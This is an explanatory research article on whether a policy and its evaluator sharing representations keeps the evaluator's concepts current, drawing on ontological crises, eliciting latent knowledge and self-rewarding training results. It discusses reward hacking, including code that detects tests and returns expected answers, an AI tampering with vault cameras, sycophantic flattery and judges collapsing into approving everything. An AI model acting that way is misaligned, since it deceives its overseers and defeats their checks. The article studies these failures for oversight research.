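# Sharing representations between a policy and its evaluator to keep the evaluator's concepts current

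## Policies, evaluators and the representations they share

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In chess the rules supply the score, but there is no such rule for a helpful answer or a well-written program, so developers train a second model to score them. The model in training is the *policy*, and any learned model whose scores steer it is an *evaluator*.

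Usually, the policy keeps learning after the evaluator has stopped. The policy can then learn distinctions that the evaluator lacks, and the evaluator's scores don't reflect them. One proposed solution is for the two models to share *representations*, the internal activations by which a network encodes its input, so that the evaluator would also have access to the distinctions the policy learns. Whether this keeps the evaluator current, and what drawbacks it has, depends a good deal on how engineers build the two networks and what each one trains on.

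### A coding model and its scorer

Suppose a company is training a language model, the policy, to write code, and one training request asks for a function that removes duplicate customers from a database. The policy writes four candidate functions. A reward model reads the request with each candidate and gives that candidate a single score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) of the better-scoring functions more probable and those of the worse-scoring ones less so, and moves on to the next batch of requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts such a run at thousands or even millions of batches. It also describes a third model, a frozen copy of the policy from before the run began. The algorithm reduces the reward when the policy's probabilities drift far from the copy's. It measures this drift with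 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The reward model's weights do not change while the policy trains. An evaluator like this is called a *frozen evaluator*, and it is the usual setup.

A reward model is mostly a language model. Its *trunk*, the body of the network, turns the text into a long list of numbers, the activations at the last layer. Its *head* is a small output layer that computes a score from these activations. In the design Lambert gives as the default, the head is one linear layer, which multiplies each activation at the final token by its own weight and adds up the products, plus a constant. With 4,096 activations, the head has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the trunk has billions. The head can use only the information in the activations, so two programs that produce identical activations get identical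 scores, however the head is trained.

Developers usually build a reward model from a *checkpoint* of a language model, which is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scoring head. The checkpoint can be the same one the policy starts from, or it can come from another company's model with a different *lineage*, the chain of pretraining and fine-tuning that produced a model.

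Some evaluators, called *generative judges*, are language models that give their verdicts in text instead of through a scoring head. In the judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, the judge is told to compare two answers impartially, ignoring their order and length. It is told to give a short explanation, then a code for the first answer, the second or a tie.

### Reward models and critics

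The other common evaluator is the *critic*, or value function. Its architecture is nearly the same as a reward model's, a language-model trunk with a small numerical head, but its training signal is quite different.

A *reward model* learns from preferences. People look at two programs for the same request and mark the better one. If the reward model gives the programs scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a probability that people prefer the first:

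P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the evaluator gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the labelled pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Developers usually make a single pass over the data because further passes risk overfitting, and the evaluator stops learning when the labels run out.

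A critic learns to forecast. At each token of an unfinished function it predicts how much reward is still to come:

V(s) = E[G | s]

Here, s is the text so far and G is the sum of the rewards from that point on. Once the finished function has been scored, training reduces the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The policy's update uses the same difference, so tokens that led to more reward than the critic forecast become more likely. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on chat models, the critic is an additional copy of the model that trains throughout the run, as Lambert explains. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, has no critic and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same request.

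The critic keeps getting new data from the current policy. Lambert contrasts value functions, which train on text the policy has just produced, with outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer is correct and train offline on fixed labels. Reward models that learn from preferences also use fixed data. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe them as optimised for preference data over a closed distribution. If the coding model starts to write in a style that no annotator has seen, the critic gets rewards for that style in the next batch, but the reward model gets no data on it until someone pays for new comparisons.

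In the coding example, however, the rewards that keep arriving are the reward model's own scores minus the drift penalty, so a critic that predicts them perfectly also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. The critic learns something independent of the reward model only when the reward comes from outside any learned model, such as from a unit test or a game score. This limits how much a result about critics can show about reward models.

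### From ontological crisis to ontological lag

The worry about outdated concepts is older than today's language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent whose goal refers to things in one model of the world, or ontology, when the agent replaces that model with a better one. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them. The goal then loses its meaning, and the agent cannot plan towards it until the goal has a new meaning, a situation called an *ontological crisis*. *Ontological Crisis*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives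 the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose motives came from a view of life the person no longer holds.

De Blanc's remedy is to find a map φ from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. He scores a new state by translating it back and applying the old utility function U, so the new utility function is U∘φ. A good map lets either model simulate the other. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, the prediction should be right. In his worked case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search finds a map that sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, so the right-hand square keeps a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as one would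 hope.

The middle of the corridor is harder to map because the new third square has no old counterpart. The map splits it almost evenly between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496). This did no harm because the goal concerned only the end of the corridor. But if the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the same map would value the new middle square at about one half. That value would come only from the matching procedure and wouldn't reflect what anybody wanted. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and intractable for large ontologies.

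His agent holds its goal and its world model in one place, whereas reinforcement learning with a learned evaluator separates them. The policy's representation keeps changing, while the goal sits in another network and depends on an older representation. Training continues even when the two representations diverge, because a reward model returns a number for any program, including programs unlike any in its training data.

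*Ontological lag* means that an evaluator's concepts have fallen behind those of the policy it scores. The phrase is not established, and searches of the web and research databases found no paper that uses it. Related papers use the terms "ontological crisis" and "objective mismatch", the latter of which Lambert and Calandra borrowed from an older branch of reinforcement learning. Objective mismatch is broader than ontological lag because it covers any mismatch between the reward model, the policy and the final evaluations in which progress on one brings no progress on another.

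Lag comes in three forms, and a shared representation need not help with all of them.

With a *missing concept*, the evaluator's representation does not contain the distinction at all. A colour-blind cook who can't tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by eye has this problem, and advice about which colour to pick doesn't help. In the coding case, the policy may have learned which functions corrupt the database when two people run them at once. If the reward model's trunk produces the same activations for the safe and unsafe versions, the reward model must give both the same score.

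With a *misread feature*, the trunk represents the distinction, but the head reads it wrongly because training fitted the head to older features. This can happen when engineers update a reward model's trunk but not its head. An activation that used to track missing error handling may now track something harmless, and the head still subtracts points for it.

With an *undetermined value*, the trunk represents the distinction and a head could read it, but no label determines how it should affect the score. A similar problem arises when someone rides an electric bicycle into a park whose sign allows bicycles and bans motor vehicles. Everyone can see the motor, but closer inspection won't settle whether the bicycle is allowed. Likewise, the coding model might begin to speed up slow queries by keeping a private copy of the customer records in memory. The reward model's activations may clearly separate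 this trick from other fixes, but if annotators never compared two programs that differed in this way, the trick's score is an accident of the training data.

An engineer can tell a missing concept from a misread feature by freezing the trunk and training a new head on labelled examples. If the new head can separate safe from unsafe functions that it was not trained on, the trunk already represented the feature. This test cannot settle an undetermined value, because the labels it would need do not exist.

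In practice lag shows up, if at all, as *reward over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the evaluator's score while true quality stalls or falls. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stricter case, in which more of the evaluator's reward means less of the true one.) Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that its score rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, attribute over-optimisation to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy shifts, which is lag or something close to it. But a score that rises and then falls does not prove lag. Lambert lists other sources of error, including reward models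 that cannot fit the preferences in the first place, and Lambert and Calandra put the best accuracy of reward models on held-out comparisons at 60 to 75% in practice, before any policy has moved. The mix of rewards can also be at fault. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, which Lambert attributes to one reward signal overpowering the primary ones.

### Degrees of sharing

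Engineers can couple a policy and its evaluator loosely or tightly, and a pair that starts out identical may have little in common by the end of a training run.

| Arrangement | Shared at the start | Still shared after training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lineages | No weights, though perhaps some of the same training text | No weights |
| Same starting checkpoint, then separate weights | The whole trunk | Only whatever resemblance survives two separate courses of training |
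| One trunk with two heads | The trunk, but not the heads | The trunk, at every step |
| Evaluator that reads the policy's activations | The policy's activations, as an extra input; the weights may be unrelated | The policy's current activations, as long as the evaluator keeps receiving them |
| Identical weights | Everything | Everything, as long as each update to the policy also reaches the scorer |

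A policy and its evaluator can develop different representations even if they start from the same checkpoint. The company in the running example might make two copies of a checkpoint, train the first on preference labels to make a reward model, and use the second as the policy. Training on the labels changes the reward model's trunk before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model then stays frozen while the policy continues to train, so the gap between their representations will probably grow.

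A policy and its evaluator continue to share representations when they are two heads on one trunk, because both heads use the same activations. Lambert describes an early network with two outputs, a verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. It kept learning to predict text while a tiny head, with only one gain and one bias parameter, scored the solution at every token. When the text output is the policy, training either output changes the trunk that the other depends on.

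An evaluator that reads the policy's activations doesn't have to come from the same base model as the policy. R2M, built by Huang and colleagues, combines the policy's last-layer activations for each answer with its own representation of the same text, giving the policy's activations more weight as the run proceeds. Its trunk stays frozen, and only the scoring head and the component that processes the policy's activations keep training. That component also compensates for the differences between the two networks.

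A policy and its evaluator commonly have identical weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and Lambert and Calandra point out that the result is one language model that both generates and scores. The weights are also identical when a language model judges its own answers in text, provided the judge is the current model. If the company lets its coding model grade its own functions but keeps the grader at last month's checkpoint, it has two models with a common origin but separate weights.

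## Theory: which kinds of lag a shared representation can remove

When a policy and its evaluator share a trunk, the evaluator's head receives whatever the policy has learned to represent, but sharing does not determine how the head should weight it. If the head is linear, we can work out by hand how sharing affects each kind of lag.

Write f(x) for the activations that the trunk produces for an output x, and w for the head's weights. The score is then

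s(x) = w·f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

This is the usual reward-model head without its constant term, which never affects a ranking. Real trunks have thousands of activations, but two are enough for most of the examples.

### Missing concepts

Suppose function x is safe and function y corrupts the database when multiple callers use it at once. If the two have identical activations, no head can separate them. Nearly identical activations are almost as bad. The gap between the scores is w·(f(x) − f(y)), so separating the functions takes very large weights, which also magnify any irrelevant variation in the same direction.

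The trunk can also represent a distinction in a form that a linear head can't use. Suppose f₁ is 1 when the function locks the customer records while it works, and f₂ is 1 when the program that calls it has already locked them. Exactly one of them should lock the records, because with no lock two users can overwrite each other's changes, and with two the program may wait for itself forever. So the good cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the bad ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The scores of the two good cases add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores of the two bad cases, so no linear head can rank both good cases above both bad ones. A deeper head could, and so could a linear head on a trunk that had learned to compute "exactly one lock" as a separate activation.

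An evaluator that is copied from the policy's checkpoint and then frozen cannot gain features the policy learns later. If the two models instead share a trunk that keeps training, the evaluator's head receives each new feature as soon as the policy learns it.

What then happens to the scores is less obvious. The trunk has a fixed number of activations, so a new concept does not come with a fresh slot whose weight is zero. It shows up as a change along some direction v in the space that the head already reads:

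f_new(x) = f_old(x) + g(x)v

Here g(x) is 1 for functions that break under simultaneous use and 0 for the rest. The score becomes w·f_old(x) + g(x)(w·v), so the head adds w·v to the score of every function with the flaw before anyone has labelled an example of it. If v pointed in a random direction, this change would usually be small, because the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations is about 1/64. But training does not pick directions at random, and nothing makes the change a penalty rather than a bonus. The live trunk therefore supplies the missing concept but leaves its effect on the score undetermined.

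The benefit of sharing also depends on which concepts the policy learns. If the only reward is the evaluator's score, and the evaluator scores safe and unsafe functions alike, the policy gets no training signal for telling them apart. It will tend to learn features that help raise the score, which may include features that mark where the score is too high. A reward from outside the evaluator, such as a stress test with two simultaneous users, is more likely to teach the policy the concept that the evaluator lacks.

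### Misread features

Let the head be w = (1, 0), and let two outputs have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first output scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first.

If both feature vectors turn 60 degrees clockwise, the first becomes (0.5, −0.87) and the second (0.87, 0.5). The same head now scores the outputs 0.5 and 0.87, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first drops to 41% and the ranking flips. No information is lost, because the vectors keep their lengths and the right angle between them, and turning them back would restore the old scores exactly. Turning the head by the same 60 degrees, to w = (0.5, −0.87), also restores the scores of 1 and 0.

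Smaller turns do less harm. After a clockwise turn of θ, the two outputs score cos θ and sin θ, so their ranking holds for any turn below 45 degrees. The gap between the scores shrinks as the turn approaches that limit. When the outputs are more alike, a smaller turn can reverse their ranking. If the second output had started at (0.9, 0.44), a turn of about 13 degrees would have been enough.

The policy's objective does not keep its features fixed. The policy's output layer applies its own weights to the activations it shares with the evaluator's head to get the probability of each token. If the activations and those weights rotate together, every token probability stays the same, and so does the KL penalty, which compares only those probabilities. In principle, a policy could therefore keep writing exactly the same programs while a frozen head on its trunk began to rank them wrongly. Real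 training also stretches and mixes features, but as long as the change is reversible, some new head can recover the old scores.

Finding that head takes no new human judgment. Engineers can pass the old labelled outputs through the current trunk and fit a head to the old labels. They could even use the old evaluator's scores as the targets, which would carry over its ranking, mistakes included. They do have to repeat the exercise as the trunk moves, or else keep the head in training throughout, as Huang and colleagues do in R2M. (If the head's training can also change the trunk, a further problem arises, which this arithmetic leaves out by holding the trunk still.)

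### Undetermined values

Suppose the trunk now has one activation for "the tests pass" and another for "the task is solved", and that the two agree in every labelled example. Developers want to reward solved tasks. Any head of the form (a, 1−a) fits the labels perfectly:

| Output | Tests pass | Task solved | Intended score | Score from the head (a, 1−a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
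| Broken function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function that detects the tests and returns the expected answers | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |

The labelled data contain only the first two rows. An output like the one in the third row scores a but should score 0, and ten thousand more examples of the first two rows would not change a.

The value of a still depends on an accident of the training method. If the head's weights start at zero and the two activations are equal, gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount and stops at a = 0.5. If the activation for passing tests is three times as large as the other, the same procedure gives the cheating function a score of 0.9. Gradient descent assigns most of the credit to the larger activation, although its size has nothing to do with what the developers want.

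Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward outputs in the third row, because they are often easier to produce. Suppose an honest attempt solves the task 30% of the time and otherwise fails the tests, while cheating passes the tests 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 for an honest attempt and 0.9a for cheating, so cheating is rewarded more whenever a is above one third. At a = 0.5, its average reward is 0.45.

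If someone gives the cheating function its intended score of 0, that single label fixes a at 0, and the head becomes (0, 1). A preference label may narrow a down less than a numerical score does. Preferring the working function to the cheating one shows only that a is below 1, although judging the cheating function exactly as bad as the broken one would also fix a at 0.

The argument applies to any number of features. A reward model's loss depends on w·(f(x) − f(y)) for each labelled pair, so if no pair differs along some direction, the labels don't affect the head's weight there. Each independent new distinction adds a direction, and the head needs at least one informative label along it. Sometimes the old data already include that label. For example, a few programs in the first batch of comparisons may have been unsafe under simultaneous use. If annotators marked them down for it, passing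 those pairs through the new trunk will give the head a usable weight. If the annotators never noticed, the weight will reflect whatever else those programs had in common.

Few labels of this kind are needed, because a single example can be more informative than the whole original dataset. But someone has to find a case where the two features predict different labels, and then label it correctly.

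### Eliciting latent knowledge

An annotator who can't tell a cheating function from a real solution will score the cheating function 1. That label also sets a to 1, so the head rewards passing the tests whether or not the task is solved, even though the trunk represents both properties.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this failure in a system that is far more capable than its supervisors. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the *predictor* takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out actions whose predicted videos look good to human supervisors. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's computation must reflect the tampering somewhere,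 because otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera would show. The network therefore contains the information the supervisors need, and the problem is how to extract it.

The first method is a shared trunk with a second head, called the *reporter*. The reporter uses all of the predictor's computation about what is happening in the vault and learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It trains on scenes that people can judge with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in scenes they can't judge.

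Two very different reporters would pass that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with the human's category for that location. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from watching that video.

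Both reporters give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly, so their training loss there is identical. If people ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. In the linear example, if "looks safe on camera" replaces passing tests and "is safe" replaces solving the task, the direct translator is the head (0, 1) and the human simulator is the head (1, 0). Both are functions of the same activations. Sharing the trunk makes the direct translator possible, which seeing only the video would not, but it does not make the human simulator any less possible. The human simulator is also not the only alternative to the direct translator. *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve*, a forum post on the problem, treats it as one case of a reporter that computes its answers from the predictor's inputs instead of using what the predictor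 has already computed.

More informative labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that makes the best inferences possible with human concepts, since the operator's tricks also rely on human concepts. AI assistants could teach people new concepts so that they can label more cases correctly. But a model may acquire some knowledge through gradient descent far more efficiently than through any process people can follow, and people would still mislabel tampering that relies on that knowledge.

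Christiano and colleagues also look for a penalty that would make training favour the translator. One candidate, a penalty on computation, is directly relevant to sharing. The predictor has already done the computation needed to infer what is happening in the vault. A translator on the same trunk can reuse it, while a simulator must also run a person's reasoning, so the penalty might favour the translator. They found this more hopeful than their earlier ideas but did not think it safe in every case, because simulating the human's reasoning might take little computation while translating from an enormous predictor might take a lot.

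Christiano and colleagues also propose penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator depends on the details of how the predictor represents the world, so many changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it keeps working after almost any change that leaves those alone. Christiano and colleagues give their own counterexample, a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later repeated the objection. When a policy's trunk keeps changing, a head that translates the policy's knowledge is the kind that suffers from misread features, whereas a head that judges by appearances may keep working for the whole run, so stability is a poor reason to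 trust a head.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and they drop a method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that shared access does not guarantee a truthful reporter, but not how often training would produce an untruthful one. They say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the truthful or the untruthful reporter. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

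### An overseer that knows what the agent knows

Although access guarantees so little, the best argument for wanting it is one Christiano had made earlier under the name *informed oversight*. An overseer, which may be a person, a model or a person assisted by models, rewards an agent according to how good its actions seem. The agent may know things about an action that the overseer does not. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent asked for an original work of art copies from an existing one. The overseer sees only the result and can't compare it with everything ever made, so it rewards the copy as if it were new.

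In a simple version of the argument, an action y has a true value U(y), and the reward is the overseer's best estimate of it, E[U(y)]. Suppose the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. If the agent then picks one action over another because the first gets more reward, the overseer must have estimated the first to be better, using information at least as good as the agent's. Nobody with less information has grounds to overrule that estimate. The argument fails without this assumption, because two actions that differ only in something the agent alone knows get the same reward. If the worse one is easier, or can be made to look slightly better, training will favour it.

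The alignment writer Wei Dai asked why the overseer could not give low marks to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano answered that this would give up every useful action whose merits the agent has learned from data but the overseer hasn't. The proposal also assumes that the overseer either understands an action or doesn't, when any action has some consequences it understands and others it doesn't.

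This is a stronger case for sharing than a general hope that the two networks will stay similar. It explains why an evaluator with good concepts can still fail if there is any gap between its knowledge and the policy's. A policy under training will tend to find that gap, for the same reason that the coding model finds the functions that detect tests. Sharing the trunk directly narrows the gap.

However, the argument requires the overseer to have knowledge, and a shared trunk gives it only activations. The wiki entry *informed oversight*, on the discussion site LessWrong, considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, and notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. In the linear example, the head encodes that understanding. The misread feature is a case where the overseer sees all the activations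 but can no longer interpret them correctly.

Christiano's own requirement is stricter still. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he defines it as a question-answering system being better informed than any particular simpler computation. An evaluator with the policy's trunk has the same features as the policy, so at best it is equally well informed. To be better informed, it needs some further advantage, such as more time to examine each answer or the ability to consult copies of itself.

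### Whose concepts the labels use

The evaluator is supposed to represent the preferences of the people who provide the labels. Sharing a trunk brings the evaluator's concepts closer to the policy's, but it does nothing to bring either model's concepts closer to those people's.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes this difficulty for an idealised human who reasons perfectly from a model of the world. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. For example, they care whether a stranger is happy but see only an apparent smile, which may be a grimace. They care about the real state of these variables, but labels record only their estimate of it. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures happen to show mass graves but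 overlooks killings that the pictures of other worlds don't show, so the AI learns to prefer atrocities that go unreported.

That much resembles the human simulator, but Wentworth also asks what a latent variable refers to outside the model that contains it. A person may value the happiness of ghosts. An AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable for ghosts, so it has no fact about them to report, even if it is honest. If the AI adopts the human's model, it predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, the inputs to the human's values may be undefined. Wentworth thinks many concepts avoid this problem. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model would find the concept useful too.

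The one-label remedy assumes that annotators can already apply the concept, as they can with "tree". A careful annotator can also determine whether a program solves the task. But annotators may never have considered whether it is acceptable for a program to keep a private copy of the customer records to run faster. If so, they have to form a view before they can give a label, and improving the shared representation won't give them one.

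Forum discussions of ontological crises have raised the same issue for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent stores estimates of how good situations are, because recomputing them each time would be too slow. When the world model improves, the stored estimates start to go wrong, since they refer to situations as the old model described them. Some people who make this argument are not alarmed by it, because human brains face the same problem and cope, and because an agent could use better concepts to improve its account of what it values. But the agent needs a reliable procedure for finding the valued concepts in the new model, which is the translation problem again.

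Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects future AI to rely more than today's language models do on a learned world model, a critic and open-ended learning that continues without human direction. He thinks this continued learning is one reason such systems will be hard to align. He also explains why better knowledge doesn't bring better values. Someone without social instincts who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but this doesn't make him want to join unless he already likes ice cream. A shared trunk passes facts from the world model to the evaluator, including facts about what other people want, but a reward or a label has to determine how much each fact should count.

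### When a head might carry over

A more optimistic view is that most of this matters little in practice. Networks may represent important features similarly across situations, so that a head fitted once keeps working and a shared trunk needs only occasional maintenance.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some support. The experimenters fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations much as a reward model's head does. Simple probes recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, including on problems harder than those in the probes' training data. The experimenters attribute this to representations in the middle layers that stay the same whether or not Bob is present. A head can therefore carry over from easy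 cases to hard ones, which Christiano and colleagues could not guarantee in the worst case.

However, the probes and the activations came from the same fixed model, whose trunk had no further training between fitting a probe and using it. The result is therefore relevant to the choice between translator and simulator but provides little evidence about misread features.

For those, the hopeful view assumes that reinforcement learning leaves the trunk mostly unchanged. Byrnes gives a reason to think so, although he is not optimistic about alignment. He argues that training after pretraining mostly favours some existing patterns of behaviour over others and creates few new ones. In his example, whose numbers he calls a guess, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training to 0.1% after pretraining, then to 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after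 training on checkable problems. In orders of magnitude, almost all of the increase comes before reinforcement learning starts. He adds that the weights change much less in the later stages, and that all this could stop being true if reinforcement learning grows enough.

Even on his numbers, a small change to the weights does not guarantee a small rotation in the features the head uses. The hopeful view holds only if the old features stay roughly where they were, within the margin the closest rankings allow, and the head gives new features a harmless or near-zero weight. The head must also have learned the intended feature in the first place, rather than another feature that always appeared with it.

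Engineers can easily check whether the features have moved by periodically running a fixed set of labelled outputs through the current trunk and the old head. If accuracy falls and re-fitting the head restores it, the features have moved. A head with a = 1 would always pass this check, because every function in the fixed set that passes its tests also solves its task.

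## Theory: how shared weights can distort the evaluator

The calculations so far assumed a fixed trunk with a head fitted to it. In a real run with a shared trunk, every update to the policy also changes weights that the evaluator uses. This creates a risk of feedback, in which training the policy changes how the evaluator assigns scores. Another risk is correlated error, in which the evaluator accepts mistakes that the policy tends to make. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that graded its own answers. They call the feedback "gradient coupling" and the shared mistakes "correlated priors".

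### Feedback through the weights

Let θ be the weights that the policy and the evaluator share. The policy gives an output y the probability π(y), and the evaluator gives any output z the score r(z). Once the policy has produced y and received a score for it, a basic training step changes the weights by

Δθ = η·A·∇log π(y)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. A is the *advantage*, or how much better y scored than expected. The gradient ∇log π(y) has one entry per weight and points in the direction that raises y's log-probability fastest.

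Now take some other output z, which may answer a completely different request. The gradient ∇r(z) lists how fast z's score changes as each weight increases. For a small step, we multiply each weight's movement by the score's sensitivity to it and add up the results:

Δr(z) ≈ ∇r(z)·Δθ = η·A·∇r(z)·∇log π(y)

Suppose there are only two shared weights, with η = 0.01 and A = 2. If ∇log π(y) = (3, 1) and ∇r(z) = (2, −1), their dot product is 5 and z's score rises by 0.1. For another output with a score gradient of (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the score falls by 0.04, even though nobody evaluated either output during this step.

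The approximation leaves out terms of order η². It gives exactly zero for an evaluator with its own weights, because changing the policy's weights then doesn't affect r(z). The derivation comes from supervised learning, where *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses the same expansion to derive how a training step on one input changes a classifier's prediction for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language models. In an example with handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the gradient similarity between two inputs stayed fairly stable throughout training. That example did not test the similarity between a policy's gradients and an evaluator's, but if that similarity is also stable, the small changes from successive steps would tend to add up.

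An obvious fix is to block gradients through the reward. The policy's objective is its average score, and when the scorer uses the same weights, the full gradient of that average is

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The term with ∇log π makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The term with ∇r raises the scores of outputs that the policy already produces. Engineers can delete the ∇r term by telling the software to treat the score as a constant, which removes the direct incentive to inflate scores. But the derivation of Δr(z) didn't use that term, so it still applies. Scores can still change as a side effect, because the policy's own update moves θ and the evaluator uses the new θ the next time it scores anything.

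The run by Dash and colleagues illustrates this. Their model answered yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the reward depended on the number that passed, so ordinary gradients could not flow through the reward anyway. Over 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test marked by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They attribute the fall to the judge growing more permissive, and call it "always-yes collapse". They trained without a KL penalty, so a more typical run might have drifted less, and correlated error probably contributed too.

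### When the change helps and when it harms

If every score rises by the same amount, the policy's training doesn't change, because only the differences between scores matter. But if scores have a ceiling, they can bunch together just below it as they rise, so that the scores of different answers barely differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy then learns very slowly, even if the evaluator ranks every pair correctly.

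Otherwise, the effect depends on how the scores of good outputs move relative to those of bad ones. Suppose the coding model is learning from a stress test to lock the customer records properly. The updates strengthen features for correct locking, and the evaluator may get better at ranking safe functions above unsafe ones without any new labels. But suppose several high-scoring functions happened to begin with a confident comment, and the updates raise the scores of all functions that begin this way. The policy then writes more such comments, and the next updates raise the scores of these functions further, even though the code is no better.

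Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, give a condition for when a policy step improves or harms the judge. They replace z's score with a loss that measures how far the judge's verdicts depart from those of a trusted oracle. A small enough policy step also improves the judge if the gradient of this loss has a positive dot product with the gradient of the policy's loss, and makes the judge worse if the dot product is negative. The result covers one step on a fixed batch, and they leave a proof about repeated steps to future work.

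In their experiments, the same recipe helped one model and harmed another. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the safety of its own answers, its agreement with the oracle (GPT-5) rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over three rounds, while a frozen copy stayed at 84.8%. Sharing therefore did more than keep the evaluator current here, but it barely improved the answers, whose quality ended at 92.2%, against 91.5% with the frozen copy as judge. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with only 71.8% agreement, and training on its own verdicts cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%.

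Zhu and colleagues also isolated the feedback by corrupting some of the larger model's labels, so that agreement started at 72.1%. After an identical first update, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points by the third round with the shared judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. Even with clean labels, the benefit was small because large helpful and harmful effects mostly cancelled out. Of the part of each update that altered the judge's verdicts on 16 test answers, 45% (by squared size) improved the judge, 40% made it worse, and the rest was too uncertain to classify.

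In an extreme case, the policy's own most common answer serves as the evaluator. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with that answer drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

### Mistakes in common

An evaluator can have the policy's blind spots even if the two share no weights that are still being trained. If a model comes out of pretraining treating an unsafe database call as safe, the policy built from it will write that call, and a frozen copy used as the evaluator will approve it.

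Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 functions, of which 100 are wrong, and the evaluator is 90% accurate, so it makes 100 mistakes. If its errors are independent of whether a function is right, it accepts about 10 of the wrong functions and rejects about 90 of the right ones. If it tends to share the coding model's blind spots, it might accept 60 of the wrong functions and reject 40 of the right ones.

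| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functions accepted | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right functions rejected | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Functions accepted | 820 | 920 |
| Share of accepted functions that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

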